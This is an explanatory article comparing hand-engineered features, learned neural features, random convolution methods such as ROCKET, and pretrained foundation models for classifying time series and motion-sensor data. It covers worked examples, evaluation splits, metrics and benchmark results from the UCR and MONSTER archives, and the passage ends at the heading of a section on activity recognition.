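# Learned and hand-engineered features for classifying time series and motion data: when each does better

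## Two ways to turn a recording into a label

Time series classification assigns a label to a sequence of measurements that a sensor or camera recorded in order. For example, a classifier might label accelerometer data from a phone as "walking" or "climbing stairs", diagnose a patient using recordings from scalp electrodes, or grade a surgeon's skill from video of their hands.

In the older of the two main approaches, an expert decides in advance which quantities to compute from the recording, such as its average or its strongest rhythm. These quantities are called hand-engineered features, and a fairly simple classifier learns to map them to labels. In the newer approach, a neural network receives the recording itself and develops its own internal quantities, called learned features, by training on labelled examples. A network that goes from raw recording to label with no hand-engineered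 step is called an end-to-end model. Learned features took over in image recognition soon after 2012, but the outcome for time series is much less settled. *Deep Learning for Time Series Classification and Extrinsic Regression* (Foumani, Miller and colleagues, 2023) notes that the leading network on the standard test collections was competitive with the best other methods but not ahead of them, and attributes this partly to the small size of those collections.

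### From window to label

Both methods start by dividing the recording into windows, fixed-length pieces that the classifier handles one at a time, because a recording may last minutes or days while the label applies to a short stretch of it. For example, Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, used the activity dataset KU-HAR. Phones carried by 89 people measured acceleration and rotation, each along three axes, 100 times a second while the people did 18 activities. Pebrianto cut the recordings into 20,037 windows of three seconds, so each window holds 300 samples on each of 6 channels, or 1,800 numbers.

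In Pebrianto, the feature pipeline reduces those 1,800 numbers to 102 by computing 17 quantities per channel. Fourteen describe the values themselves: mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, median, the 25th and 75th percentiles and the distance between them, root mean square, mean absolute deviation, energy, skewness, kurtosis, and the rate at which the signal crosses zero. The other three come from the power spectrum, which shows how much of the signal's power lies at each frequency: the dominant frequency, the spectrum's centre of gravity, and its entropy (how evenly the power spreads out). A classifier then trains on the 102 numbers. Logistic regression, about the simplest choice, computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, are more common with hand-engineered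 features; XGBoost and LightGBM are the usual versions.

An end-to-end model takes the 1,800 numbers more or less as they are. Its first step is usually a one-dimensional convolution, which slides filters along the series. Each filter is a short row of weights, say 25. The network lines the filter up with the first 25 samples, multiplies each sample by the matching weight and adds up the products, then moves the filter one sample along and repeats. This produces a new series with large values wherever the signal resembles the filter. A layer applies dozens of filters, followed by a simple nonlinear step such as setting negative values to zero. Pooling then shortens the series by keeping only the mean or the maximum of each stretch, so that the exact timing of a pattern matters less. Later layers convolve the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to longer and more complicated patterns.

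Some networks add recurrent layers, which process the series one step at a time and update a running summary, so an event early in the window can still affect the result at the end. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Attention computes a weight for each moment and takes a weighted average, so it combines distant moments directly rather than step by step. The last layer of most of these networks is logistic regression on the outputs of the earlier layers.

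*Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* (2017), a study of networks for brain recordings, expresses a classifier as f(X) = g(φ(X)), where X is the window, φ turns it into features, and g turns the features into a label. Both pipelines fit this form. With hand-engineered features, an expert fixes φ and training sets only g, though some older methods also fit a few parameters inside φ in a separate step. In an end-to-end model, training sets φ and g together.

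### A worked example: two steps a second

Suppose someone walks at two steps per second with a phone that samples vertical acceleration 50 times a second. Real walking is messier, but a fair sketch of the signal, in metres per second squared, is

x(n) = 9.8 + 3 sin(2π · 2n / 50).

The 9.8 is gravity and the 3 is the size of the bounce. A three-second window has 150 samples and covers six steps of 25 samples each.

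The bounce averages out over whole steps, so the mean is 9.8. The standard deviation of a sine wave is its amplitude divided by √2, here 3 / 1.414 = 2.12. To find the dominant frequency, the engineer subtracts the mean and computes a Fourier transform, which measures how much of the signal lies at each multiple of 1/3 Hz, the finest spacing three seconds of data can resolve, up to 25 Hz. All of the power is at 2 Hz, so that is the dominant frequency. A classifier can use these three numbers to separate walking from sitting still, which has a standard deviation close to zero, and probably from running, which has a faster rhythm and a larger bounce.

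Now do the same with the parts of a network. Take a filter of 25 weights shaped like one full cycle of a 2 Hz wave:

w(k) = (2/25) cos(2πk / 25), for k = 0 to 24.

The weights add up to zero, so gravity drops out. The bounce passes through at full size, and the output is 3 sin(2π · 2n / 50). Squaring the output and averaging it over the 126 positions where the filter fits inside the window gives about 4.5, the signal's power at 2 Hz. The square root of that, 2.12, matches the standard deviation because this signal contains no other rhythm. If the phone also rattled at 4 Hz, the standard deviation would go up but the filter's result would not, since exactly two cycles of the rattle fit under the filter and cancel. A slow sway at 1 Hz still gets through at a little over 40% of its size, and a longer filter would suppress it more.

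A network can convolve, square and average. *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* introduced a shallow network designed to mirror an established method that used the power in frequency bands. The network applies a filter over time and another across electrodes, then squares, averages and takes a logarithm.

So a network can represent the engineer's feature, but training may not find it. In *xEEGNet*, Zanola, Tshimanga and colleagues (2025) trained that shallow network to classify brain recordings from 88 people as Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or healthy. The filters in its first layer barely moved from their random starting values. The team replaced them with seven fixed filters, one for each standard band of brain rhythms, and simplified the rest of the network, which left 168 trainable weights, about 200 times fewer than before.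 Median accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The task was hard for both networks, and the small one's accuracy ranged from 34.4% to 74.5% depending on how people were split into training and test sets, so this doesn't prove that filters fixed by an expert are generally as good. But with 88 people, being able to adjust the filters helped very little.

### Few weights or many

Logistic regression on the 102 features has (102 + 1) × 18 = 1,854 weights, counting one constant for each of the 18 classes. A single convolutional layer with 64 filters, each 5 samples long and spanning 6 channels, has 64 × (6 × 5 + 1) = 1,984. A second layer with 128 filters of the same length adds 128 × (64 × 5 + 1) = 41,088. Pebrianto's four networks had between 38,770 and 316,179 weights on this dataset.

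More adjustable weights mean more ways to fit the training data, accidents included. Statisticians separate two sources of error here. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited training data, because the model cannot express the right rule. Variance is the error that comes from the particular sample: train again on other people and a somewhat different model comes out. For squared error the two add up exactly, as expected error = bias² + variance + noise, and for classification the same reasoning holds more loosely. Fixed features with a simple classifier have low variance and may have high bias, and a large network is usually the other way round. Variance shrinks as the data grow and bias does not. One should therefore expect fixed features to do better when labelled examples are few, and a network to overtake them at some point. (Counting weights is a crude guide to variance.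 A model with a great many weights can still have low variance if training penalises large ones, and trees have no such weights to count.)

In *MONSTER*, Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025) plotted such a crossing on satellite measurements of farmland. A network with one layer of random, untrained filters made fewer errors than an ordinary two-layer network on small training sets, but more on large ones. The researchers warn that curves like these also depend on how well each model suits the task. Foumani and colleagues report that one attention-based network beat a fast method built on random convolution features (summaries of a series after it passes through many randomly generated filters) once there were more than 10,000 training examples. That figure comes from comparing those two methods and is not a general threshold.

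But a fixed list of features limits what any classifier can find. All 17 of these features, including the mean, percentiles, zero crossings and power spectrum, stay the same when an accelerometer channel is played backwards. When a person sits down, vertical acceleration first dips below gravity and then rises above it, and when they stand up, the rise comes first. If standing up were exactly sitting down in reverse, no classifier could separate the two from these accelerometer features, however many labelled examples it had. (The gyroscope would help, because rotation changes sign.) A filter with negative weights followed by positive ones, with a maximum taken over the window, would separate them. An engineer could get the same result by adding the time of the peak minus the time of the dip as a feature, but only after noticing the problem.

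### Who is in the test set

All this concerns error on new data, which depends heavily on what counts as new. A random split assigns windows to the training and test sets by chance, so both usually contain windows from the same person. A grouped split puts all the data from one person, surgeon or hospital in the same set.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with four imaginary people whom a classifier has to diagnose from walking speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Under a grouped split, the classifier misdiagnoses the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so its accuracy is roughly 50%. With ten measurements per person and a random split, its accuracy reaches 100%, because it can recognise each person from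 their other nine measurements without learning anything about the disease.

Random splits inflate scores on real data too, in both pipelines. Saeb and colleagues trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on the 561 hand-engineered features of UCI-HAR, a dataset of 30 people doing six activities. The error was about 2% with random splits and 7% to 9% with grouped ones. Pebrianto tested one of the networks with both kinds of split, and the random split raised its score by 0.033 on UCI-HAR and 0.093 on KU-HAR, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither study compared the inflation for features and networks, so it is hard to say which pipeline's scores a random split inflates more.

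Overlapping windows make things worse, because consecutive windows of L samples that start s samples apart share (L − s)/L of their data. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports tests with L = 700 and s = 1. At that overlap of 99.86%, a random split puts near-copies of most test windows into the training set. Raising the step from 2 to 100 samples lowered the random-split score by a median of 0.256. Grouped splits prevent this leak, but overlap still makes results look more certain than they are. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) notes that a 75% overlap gives about four times as many test windows as no overlap, but far fewer than four times as many independent tests.

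Random splits remain common. Almost half of the clinical studies that Saeb and colleagues reviewed used them. Only eight of the 52 more recent studies reviewed in *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* held out one person at a time. The median reported accuracy was 90% among studies that used standard k-fold cross-validation and 85% among those that held people out, though the studies also differed in other ways.

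Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, describe a problem that a grouped split does not expose. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a classifier can diagnose by age. They also advise against testing on one person at a time, because an error estimate from so small a test set is unreliable. The sensible rule seems to be the one Saeb and colleagues start from, that the split should copy the intended use. A tool for new patients should be tested on unseen people, a tool that follows one patient on that patient's later recordings, and a tool for new hospitals on unseen hospitals.

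Any such difference between the training data and the data people use the model on is a distribution shift. Burzer, King and colleagues (2026), in *HARENA*, tested 16 network designs on 29 activity datasets and found that performance dropped by a median of 15 points on unseen people, about three times the typical spread between the designs. New people are only one kind of shift. A grouped split within one dataset usually keeps the same device and recording procedure, so it doesn't test the effect of changing them.

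### Two scores

Accuracy, the share of windows that the classifier labels correctly, misleads when some classes are rare. Suppose 95 windows show walking and 5 show a fall, and a classifier answers "walking" every time. Its accuracy is 95%. The F1 score treats each class separately and combines precision (the share of the "fall" answers that were right) with recall (the share of real falls that the classifier caught) as

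F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Here F1 is 0.97 for walking and 0 for falls, so macro-F1 is 0.49.

AUROC applies to two-way decisions in which the classifier gives each case a score. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a cut-off. For the same reason, a clinic can't work out from a good AUROC how many false alarms to expect.

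### Networks that come already trained

Raw recordings are easier to collect than labels. Researchers therefore train a large network, called a foundation model, on many unlabelled recordings, for instance by hiding parts of each recording and having the network fill them in. They can then reuse this network as φ for many tasks, usually through a linear probe or fine-tuning. A linear probe keeps φ fixed and trains only a simple classifier g on its output. Fine-tuning also continues to train φ, starting from the pretrained weights.

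Like the feature pipeline, the linear probe trains a classifier on a fixed set of features, but no expert has to write the list. With 384 features and 18 classes, it would need 385 × 18 = 6,930 weights, far fewer than a whole network. Fine-tuning also adjusts the pretrained network's weights, which makes it more flexible but does not always improve the results. Li, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *IMU-Bench*, pretrained a network of about 21 million weights on some 280 hours of wrist motion. On four activity datasets, the linear probe averaged a macro-F1 of 57.8 (out of 100), and fine-tuning raised this to 63.9. On a gesture dataset, fine-tuning lowered it from 64.7 to 54.2, while the same network trained from scratch scored 60.8. The gesture dataset has only 1.9 hours of data, but fine-tuning helped on one of the activity datasets that is also small, so size alone does not explain the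 drop.

### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison gives both sides the same windows and the same splits. Equal tuning effort is harder to arrange. Nearly every method has settings to choose, and the more of them a team tries, the better its method looks. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) recalls a 2012 demonstration that the apparent advantage of one search method over another depends on how much computing each receives. In forecasting, *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) reports that minimal tuning lifted simple baselines by 7 to 9 points, though this is probably an overestimate because the settings were chosen using the test set. Most foundation models also need some tuning to be competitive, so *TimEE* (2026) gives both default and tuned results for them.

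One option is to tune nothing, as Pebrianto did. Burzer and colleagues similarly trained every network with the same settings. This treats all methods alike but may not be fair, because default settings hurt some methods more than others. The results also depend on which version of each approach is compared. Burzer and colleagues gave their non-neural classifiers only the minimal feature set of tsfresh, a feature library. To treat both datasets alike, Pebrianto computed 17 features per channel on UCI-HAR instead of using the 561 features that come with it. These choices are reasonable, but they limit the comparison to modest feature sets, and an expert who spent a month on one dataset might do better.

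Pretrained networks should also be compared with strong methods that need no pretraining. In *Big Models, Small Gains*, Jain, Kar and colleagues (2026) froze two networks pretrained to forecast time series and compared their features with those of copies with random weights. Pretraining helped on five of six datasets, by up to 23 points. But the best frozen features were reliably worse than the best of four strong methods without pretraining in 15 of 17 settings, and tied in the other two.

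Part of the gap arose because both networks rescale each channel before processing it, which discards the mean and the standard deviation, the first two features in the walking example. Adding simple statistics like these back, which makes the classifier a hybrid of hand-engineered and learned features, recovered 6 to 9 points on UCI-HAR. Jain and colleagues also changed only the random seed of one baseline on a brain-recording dataset, using 1% of the labels, and its accuracy moved from 59.1% to 65.5%. A difference of two or three points between a network and a set of features, from a single run on a dataset like that, is weak evidence that either is better.

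## Short series of many kinds: the UCR archive

To learn which kind of classifier works better in general, researchers compare them on many datasets. Most use the UCR archive, a free collection from the University of California, Riverside. It has 128 datasets, each a labelled set of series with one value per step, and in 112 of them all the series have the same length. Some contain sensor readings, heart recordings, gestures or the electricity use of household devices. Others do not involve time. Several list a sample's response at each wavelength of light, and many trace the outline of an object in an image as a row of numbers.

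Most of the datasets are small. Dempster and colleagues, who built the MONSTER archive of larger datasets, report a median training set size of 217 series across 142 commonly used datasets. One gesture dataset recorded with a Wii remote has 50 training series for ten gestures, or five per gesture on average. Its test set also has 50 series, so each misclassified series lowers accuracy by two percentage points.

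### The first bake-off

In *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off*, Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2016) rewrote 18 published algorithms in one programming language and tested them on the 85 datasets then in the archive. Nearly all earlier papers had used only the single training and test split that comes with each dataset. Bagnall and colleagues instead drew 100 splits per dataset, because another researcher had run the same deterministic algorithm on the same data and got accuracies that differed from theirs by up to 6% on some datasets. The results differed because one copy of the data had six decimal places and the other had eight.

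The study compared 18 algorithms with two benchmarks. The first, one nearest neighbour with dynamic time warping, stretches and squeezes the time axis to line up a new series with each training series, then gives it the label of the most similar one. The second, rotation forest, is an ensemble of decision trees that treats each time step as an unrelated column in a table. Only nine of the 18 algorithms were significantly more accurate than both benchmarks. COTE, which the team had developed itself, was the most accurate by a wide margin. It combines 35 classifiers built on several representations of a series and was on average more than 8% more accurate than either benchmark. The comparison had no category for deep networks.

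### The second bake-off

Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023), in *Bake off redux*, repeated the comparison on the 112 equal-length datasets and then on 30 more. They sorted the algorithms into eight families, compared those within each family, and then compared the best from each. Three of the families are most relevant here.

Feature-based methods compute summary quantities over the whole series. The best of them, FreshPRINCE, computes all of the nearly 800 features in the TSFresh library and trains a rotation forest on them. A much smaller set, catch22, was selected from more than 7,700 features. Its developers removed those sensitive to a series' mean and variance, scored the rest on the UCR datasets, grouped the ones that behaved alike and kept one from each of 22 groups. Dropping the mean and variance makes sense for this archive because researchers usually rescale every series to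 mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before classifying it. But in the walking example, the mean and variance were two of the three useful features, so rescaling removes some of the information an engineer would try first.

The InceptionTime networks lead the deep learning family. InceptionTime trains five copies of one convolutional network from different random starting weights and combines their predictions. Each copy runs filters of several lengths side by side in the same layer, so it can respond to both short and long patterns. H-InceptionTime adds some fixed filters that detect rises, falls and peaks. The best deep network in the study is therefore, strictly speaking, a hybrid, although the fixed filters added only 0.2 points.

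HIVE-COTE 2, a descendant of COTE, is the best of the hybrid classifiers, which combine several representations. It has four modules, none of them a deep network. One measures how closely a series matches short stretches taken from the training data (shapelets). Another turns windows into short "words" and counts them, the third computes statistics over random intervals, and the last is an ensemble built on random convolution features. HIVE-COTE 2 weights each module's prediction according to the module's estimated accuracy.

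Middlehurst and colleagues averaged each finalist's accuracy over 30 splits of each dataset, ranked the eight methods on each dataset from 1 (best) to 8, and averaged the ranks. They then tested pairs of methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which orders the accuracy differences on the datasets by size, ignoring their sign, and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same method. Eight methods make 28 pairs, and with that many tests some would look significant by chance. The Holm correction therefore lowers the thresholds, so that at the 5% level the smallest p-value has to fall below 0.05/28, the next below 0.05/27, and so on.

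Average ranks ignore the size of a difference. If one method beats another by 0.1 points on 60 datasets and loses by 20 points on the other 52, it still gets the better rank, so it helps to look at mean accuracy too:

| Method | Where its features come from | Mean accuracy, 112 datasets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE 2 | Four kinds of representation | 89.1% | 0.968 |
| MultiRocket-Hydra | Untrained filters | 88.4% | 0.913 |
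| H-InceptionTime | Mostly learned | 87.6% | 0.959 |
| ROCKET | Random filters | 86.8% | 0.903 |
| QUANT | Quantiles over intervals | 86.7% | 0.962 |
| FreshPRINCE | Feature library | 85.5% | 0.958 |
| ResNet (an older deep network) | Learned | 83.3% | 0.940 |
| catch22 | 22 selected features | 79.5% | 0.929 |
| Dynamic time warping | None (distance between series) | 75.6% | 0.820 |

H-InceptionTime, a neural network, was more accurate than FreshPRINCE on 72 datasets and less accurate on 37, but its average accuracy was only about two points higher, and its AUROC was practically the same. (The two methods with untrained filters have low AUROC because their linear classifier outputs a label rather than a probability.) QUANT, an interval method, is also hand-engineered. It repeatedly halves the series and computes quantiles of each piece, does the same for the first and second derivatives and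 the Fourier transform, and trains randomised decision trees on the results. Its accuracy came within a point of H-InceptionTime's.

The choice of features mattered less than one might expect. TSFresh with its own feature selection and a random forest reached 79.9%. FreshPRINCE, which uses the same library without the selection and with a rotation forest, reached 85.5%. Changing the steps after feature extraction therefore gained more than five points, over twice the gap between FreshPRINCE and the best network.

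The 30 further datasets served as a check, because developers had spent years judging their algorithms on the other 112. This applies especially to HIVE-COTE, which comes from the same group as the bake-offs. On the new datasets, MultiRocket-Hydra, HIVE-COTE 2, QUANT, FreshPRINCE and one shapelet method formed the top group, with no significant differences between them. H-InceptionTime was not in that group. The 30 datasets are a small sample and lean towards sensors and motion. On the motion problems, H-InceptionTime had the worst average rank of the eight methods and QUANT had the best. On the human activity recognition problems, however, H-InceptionTime ranked ahead of both QUANT and FreshPRINCE. The 142 datasets are spread over eight problem types, so each of these ranks depends on few datasets.

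Middlehurst and colleagues found that papers on deep networks for these problems often choose when to stop training by looking at the test accuracy, leave out datasets without explanation and compare only with other networks. They knew of no newer network that could realistically claim to beat InceptionTime and H-InceptionTime. They also found that H-InceptionTime sometimes does very badly on a dataset where other methods do fine, which lowers its average.

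### ROCKET, step by step

ROCKET and its relatives are the most awkward entries in the table, since no expert wrote their features and no training produced them. Dempster, Petitjean and Webb (2019), in *ROCKET*, generate 10,000 convolution filters and never train them. For each filter the algorithm draws five things at random:

- **Length** ℓ: 7, 9 or 11, with equal probability.
- **Weights**: ℓ numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The algorithm then subtracts their average so that they add up to zero.
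- **Bias**: a number between −1 and 1, which it adds to every output of the filter.
- **Dilation** d: the spacing between the samples that the weights multiply. With d = 1 they multiply neighbouring samples, with d = 2 every second sample, and so on. The formula is d = ⌊2^x⌋, where x is uniform between 0 and log₂((L − 1)/(ℓ − 1)) and L is the length of the series.
- **Padding**: in half of the cases, zeros at both ends of the series, so that the filter can also be centred on the first and last samples.

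For a window of 150 samples and a filter of length 9, x ranges from 0 to 4.22, so d ranges from 1 to 18. About a quarter of such filters have d = 1 and span nine samples. At d = 18, a filter spans 145 samples, nearly the whole window. Drawing x uniformly, rather than d, gives each doubling of d the same share of the filters.

Each filter then slides along the series as in an ordinary network, and the algorithm keeps two numbers from its output: the maximum and the proportion of positive values. For example, suppose a filter, shorter than the real ones, has weights (−1, 2, −1) and bias −0.5, and the series is 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0. With d = 1 the outputs are −2.5, 5.5, −2.5, −1.5, −2.5 and 3.5. The maximum is 5.5 and the proportion of positive values is 2/6, with one positive value for each peak in the series. With d = 2 the first output uses the first, third and fifth samples, and the four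 outputs are 7.5, 0.5, −6.5 and −1.5, so the maximum is 7.5 and the proportion is 2/4. The maximum measures the strength of the strongest match, and the proportion measures how much of the series resembles the pattern. The bias shifts the threshold for a match. Dempster and colleagues found that the proportion of positive values contributed more to ROCKET's accuracy than any other part of the design.

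Ten thousand filters with two numbers each turn every series into 20,000 numbers. ROCKET feeds these to a ridge classifier, a linear model that chooses its weights w to minimise

Σ (y − w·z)² + λ Σ w²

where z is the vector of 20,000 numbers and y codes the class. With a few hundred training series, infinitely many settings of w would fit the training labels perfectly. The second term makes large weights costly, so the classifier settles on a solution that spreads small weights over many features. Cross-validation on the training data picks λ, the only setting that needs tuning. When there are many more training series than features, logistic regression takes over from ridge.

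ROCKET took 1 hour 50 minutes to train and test on all 85 datasets of the first bake-off using a single processor core, while InceptionTime took more than six days on graphics processors.

### Neither expert nor trained

ROCKET's filters and linear classifier together amount to a network with one convolutional layer whose filters keep their random starting values. In the notation f(X) = g(φ(X)), φ has the form of a network layer but is fixed, like an engineer's feature list. ROCKET beat the feature libraries and came within a point of the best networks, and its successors overtook those networks. These results suggest that accuracy depends on more than expert knowledge and learning from data, because ROCKET's filters come from neither.

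Dempster and colleagues suggest that good filters may be hard to learn from a small dataset, in which case random filters would do almost as well. Consistent with this, the first-layer filters of the brain-recording network that Zanola and colleagues examined hardly changed during training. On this view, a network does well on short series mostly because it has many local patterns at many scales, and a heavily penalised linear classifier can pick out the useful ones.

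ROCKET does not depend on its filters being random. *MINIROCKET* (Dempster, Schmidt and Webb, 2020) replaces them with an almost fully fixed set of length-9 filters that use only two weight values, −1 and 2, and keeps only the proportion of positive values in each filter's output. It is essentially as accurate as ROCKET and up to 75 times faster. MultiRocket adds three more summaries of each filter's output and also applies the filters to the differences between neighbouring samples, for about 50,000 features in all. *HYDRA* (2022) arranges filters in groups and counts how often each filter in a group matches best, much as the dictionary methods count words. MultiRocket-Hydra, in the table, combines MultiRocket and HYDRA.

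Designing the filters still took expertise. Dempster, Petitjean and Webb tried out the lengths, weights and summaries on 40 of the archive's datasets and kept what worked. But they were deciding which kinds of filter are useful for series in general, which required no knowledge of gestures or heartbeats. The resulting features are harder to explain, because the proportion of positive values under filter 7,312 means little to anyone, whereas an engineer can tell a doctor that the dominant frequency was too low.

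### What small and tidy datasets can show

One would expect the order of the methods to depend on the size of the training set, and it does to some extent. Middlehurst and colleagues split the 142 datasets into four groups by training size and gave the average rank of each finalist:

| Training series | Datasets | HIVE-COTE 2 | MultiRocket-Hydra | H-InceptionTime | QUANT | FreshPRINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
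| 1–99 | 42 | 2.70 | 3.68 | 5.20 | 4.58 | 5.48 |
| 100–299 | 32 | 2.81 | 3.39 | 4.20 | 4.80 | 6.28 |
| 300–699 | 47 | 3.26 | 3.17 | 4.32 | 4.50 | 5.15 |
| 700 or more | 21 | 3.71 | 2.67 | 3.86 | 4.14 | 4.62 |

The network rises from sixth to third of the eight as training sets grow. But FreshPRINCE improves too, and the gap between them is about the same in the two groups with the largest training sets. Even those training sets are small for deep learning, as the largest in the first bake-off had 8,926 series. Middlehurst and colleagues doubt that size is the main obstacle. They think networks transformed image recognition because images share a structure that a network can exploit, and that a collection mixing heartbeats, spectra and leaf-like outlines has no such structure.

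The archive also tests the use of temporal order less than its name suggests. In *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025) drew one random reordering of the time steps for each dataset and applied it to every series in both the training and test sets. This disrupts patterns such as a rise followed by a fall, but it doesn't affect a method that treats the time steps as unrelated columns in a table. They trained MiniRocket and catch22 five times each on the original and shuffled versions, and counted a dataset as insensitive to order if the drop in accuracy was no larger than the sum of the standard deviations for the two versions.

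By this rule, 38 of the 112 datasets were insensitive to shuffling for MiniRocket and 36 for catch22, about a third each. On 12 datasets for each method, accuracy was at least as high on the shuffled version as on the original. Zhang and colleagues also compared rotation forest, which ignores time order, with HIVE-COTE 2 on the original data, and the two were just as close on 44 datasets. The rule is generous, because accuracy on a small dataset varies so much from run to run that a real loss can fall within the standard deviations. I would read the third as an upper estimate of the share of datasets where order doesn't matter at all.

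Some datasets in the archive suit methods that depend on fixed positions. In Strawberry, position 100 is the same wavelength in every series, so the data are really a table. In others, someone cut the recordings so that the bump that distinguishes the classes always falls at about the same place. To make order matter, Zhang and colleagues padded both ends of each series with slowly wandering random lines of random length, so that the bump's position varies between series. Methods that depend on fixed positions then dropped sharply in the ranking. Data from a phone in a pocket are more like the padded version, because nobody marks the start of each step.

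The 30 splits in *Bake off redux* preserve the proportions of the classes, but the procedure doesn't prevent one person's recordings from appearing in both the training and test sets. For datasets with people in them, the results are therefore closer to those from random splits than from grouped ones, and they are weak evidence of how well a classifier would perform on someone new.

### When the datasets are large

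MONSTER has 29 datasets, with between 10,299 and 59 million series each. HIVE-COTE 2 is impractical at this scale because, as *The Meta-Learning Gap* (2025) notes, it takes too long to train. Dempster and colleagues compared four networks with QUANT, Hydra and randomised trees trained on the raw values. The mean error was 18.8% for QUANT, 19.5% for ConvTran (a network that combines convolution with attention), 19.7% for H-InceptionTime and 22.7% for Hydra. ConvTran beat QUANT on 16 datasets and lost on 13, while H-InceptionTime beat QUANT on 17 and lost on 12. Neither difference is close to statistically significant.

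Whether networks gain from more data therefore depends on the method they are compared with. H-InceptionTime's lead over Hydra grew from 0.6 points on the UCR datasets to 3 points here, with wins on 24 of 29 datasets. This agrees with Foumani and colleagues' finding that ConvTran overtakes ROCKET at about 10,000 training examples. Against QUANT, H-InceptionTime's 0.9-point lead on UCR became a 0.9-point deficit. A plausible explanation is that large datasets exhaust the limited capacity of Hydra's linear classifier, while QUANT's trees keep growing with more examples. The linear classifier may therefore limit accuracy on large datasets more than the fixed features do.

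Caution is needed because the two archives differ in subject as well as size. Dempster and colleagues also limited training to about 24 hours or one pass through the data per fold, whichever was longer, which probably held the networks back on the largest datasets. A few datasets also strongly affect the averages. On the satellite data from French farmland, every method did poorly except QUANT and the plain trees. The two simplest networks failed on the audio recordings, probably because their filters cover too short a stretch of a long sound.

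A dataset with many windows can also contain little data. One brain-recording dataset in MONSTER has 12,289 windows, but they come from 13 people who each sat for two minutes with their eyes open and two with them closed. The windows are two seconds long and start a quarter of a second apart, so the whole dataset is about 52 minutes of recording. Another dataset has 17,386 windows of daily activities from four people. For data of this kind, MONSTER mostly tests on people left out of training, so a network has to generalise to a new person after training on only a few, however many windows there are.

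Saadatmand, Webb and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification*, have since lowered the best mean error on MONSTER to 18.7% with a network of only about 25,000 weights. At every time step, the network updates a set of internal values, each of which fades and oscillates at its own learned rate. This is equivalent to running learned filters as long as the series itself. QUANT's 18.8% in the original MONSTER results is practically the same, but the network was more consistent across folds and had the lowest average error of the 15 methods in the new study. Its advantage was largest on audio, where series run from 600 to about 48,000 samples and its average rank was 2.28, against 3.71 for ConvTran, 5.42 for Hydra and 7.57 for QUANT. Larger general-purpose networks did worse. A standard transformer, the attention-based design behind language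 models, needed over 30 times as much computation and ranked 8.5 on average over the whole archive.

### Networks that someone else has trained

Pretraining is another way to deal with small training sets, and it is usually tested on the UCR archive. *Mantis* (Feofanov, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a small foundation model pretrained only on synthetic series. Pretraining takes two random crops of the same series, stretches them back to full length, and trains the network to give them similar outputs while giving different series dissimilar ones. The network also receives the mean and standard deviation of each raw patch, so it keeps the scale information that many pretrained networks discard.

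The researchers kept each network's pretrained weights fixed and trained a random forest on its output. Averaged over the 128 UCR datasets, Mantis reached 82.0%. Two networks pretrained for forecasting reached about 80%. MOMENT, a large network that learned by filling in hidden parts of series, reached 77.9%, and NuTime, an earlier network for classification, reached 77.3%. An extended version of catch22, which adds statistics computed over patches, reached 79.7%. A few dozen kinds of hand-engineered features therefore did better than two foundation models and about as well as two others. A hybrid that combined these features with Mantis's output was more accurate than Mantis alone.

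The choice of classifier trained on the features affected accuracy more than the choice of network. With the same Mantis features, accuracy on UCR ranged from 66.9%, for a linear layer without any rescaling, to 83.7%, for logistic regression on standardised features. The best and worst foundation models in the comparison were less than five points apart. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same classifier and rescaling.

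Cüppers and Vreeken (2026), in *In-Context Time Series Classification with Random Convolutional Features*, combined MultiRocket and Hydra features with a pretrained classifier, the reverse of using a pretrained network for the features and a simple classifier. The classifier, TabPFN-3, is a transformer that learned to predict missing labels from many synthetic tables. It receives the labelled training examples together with the new series and predicts the label without changing its weights, which is what "in-context" means. On the 112 UCR datasets this method reached 89.2%, against 89.1% for HIVE-COTE 2 and 88.4% for MultiRocket-Hydra. Their average ranks, in the same order, were 3.27, 3.41 and 3.88, with H-InceptionTime at 4.95 and FreshPRINCE at 6.54. The method's lead is significant over MultiRocket-Hydra but not over HIVE-COTE 2.

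The pretrained classifier also needed far fewer features. With only about 1,500, it reached 88.5%, roughly 12 points more than a ridge classifier given the same features. ROCKET's linear classifier seems to need tens of thousands of features partly because it can only combine them by adding them up. When Cüppers and Vreeken kept only a tenth of the labels, a median of 23 training series per dataset, the pretrained classifier averaged 65.4% and ridge 58.9%.

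These results are for single-channel series, but most wearables and brain recordings have several channels. For multichannel series, Cüppers and Vreeken used 71 datasets from the archive that *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026) describes. HIVE-COTE 2 led with 80.5%, followed by MultiRocket-Hydra with 79.7% and the in-context method with 79.5%, with no significant differences among the three. FreshPRINCE was close behind at 79.2%. H-InceptionTime averaged 73.1%, six points below FreshPRINCE, which it had beaten by two points on single-channel series. It also averaged less than catch22, at 75.6%, although the two had almost the same average rank.

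## Recognising activities from motion sensors: new people, devices and datasets

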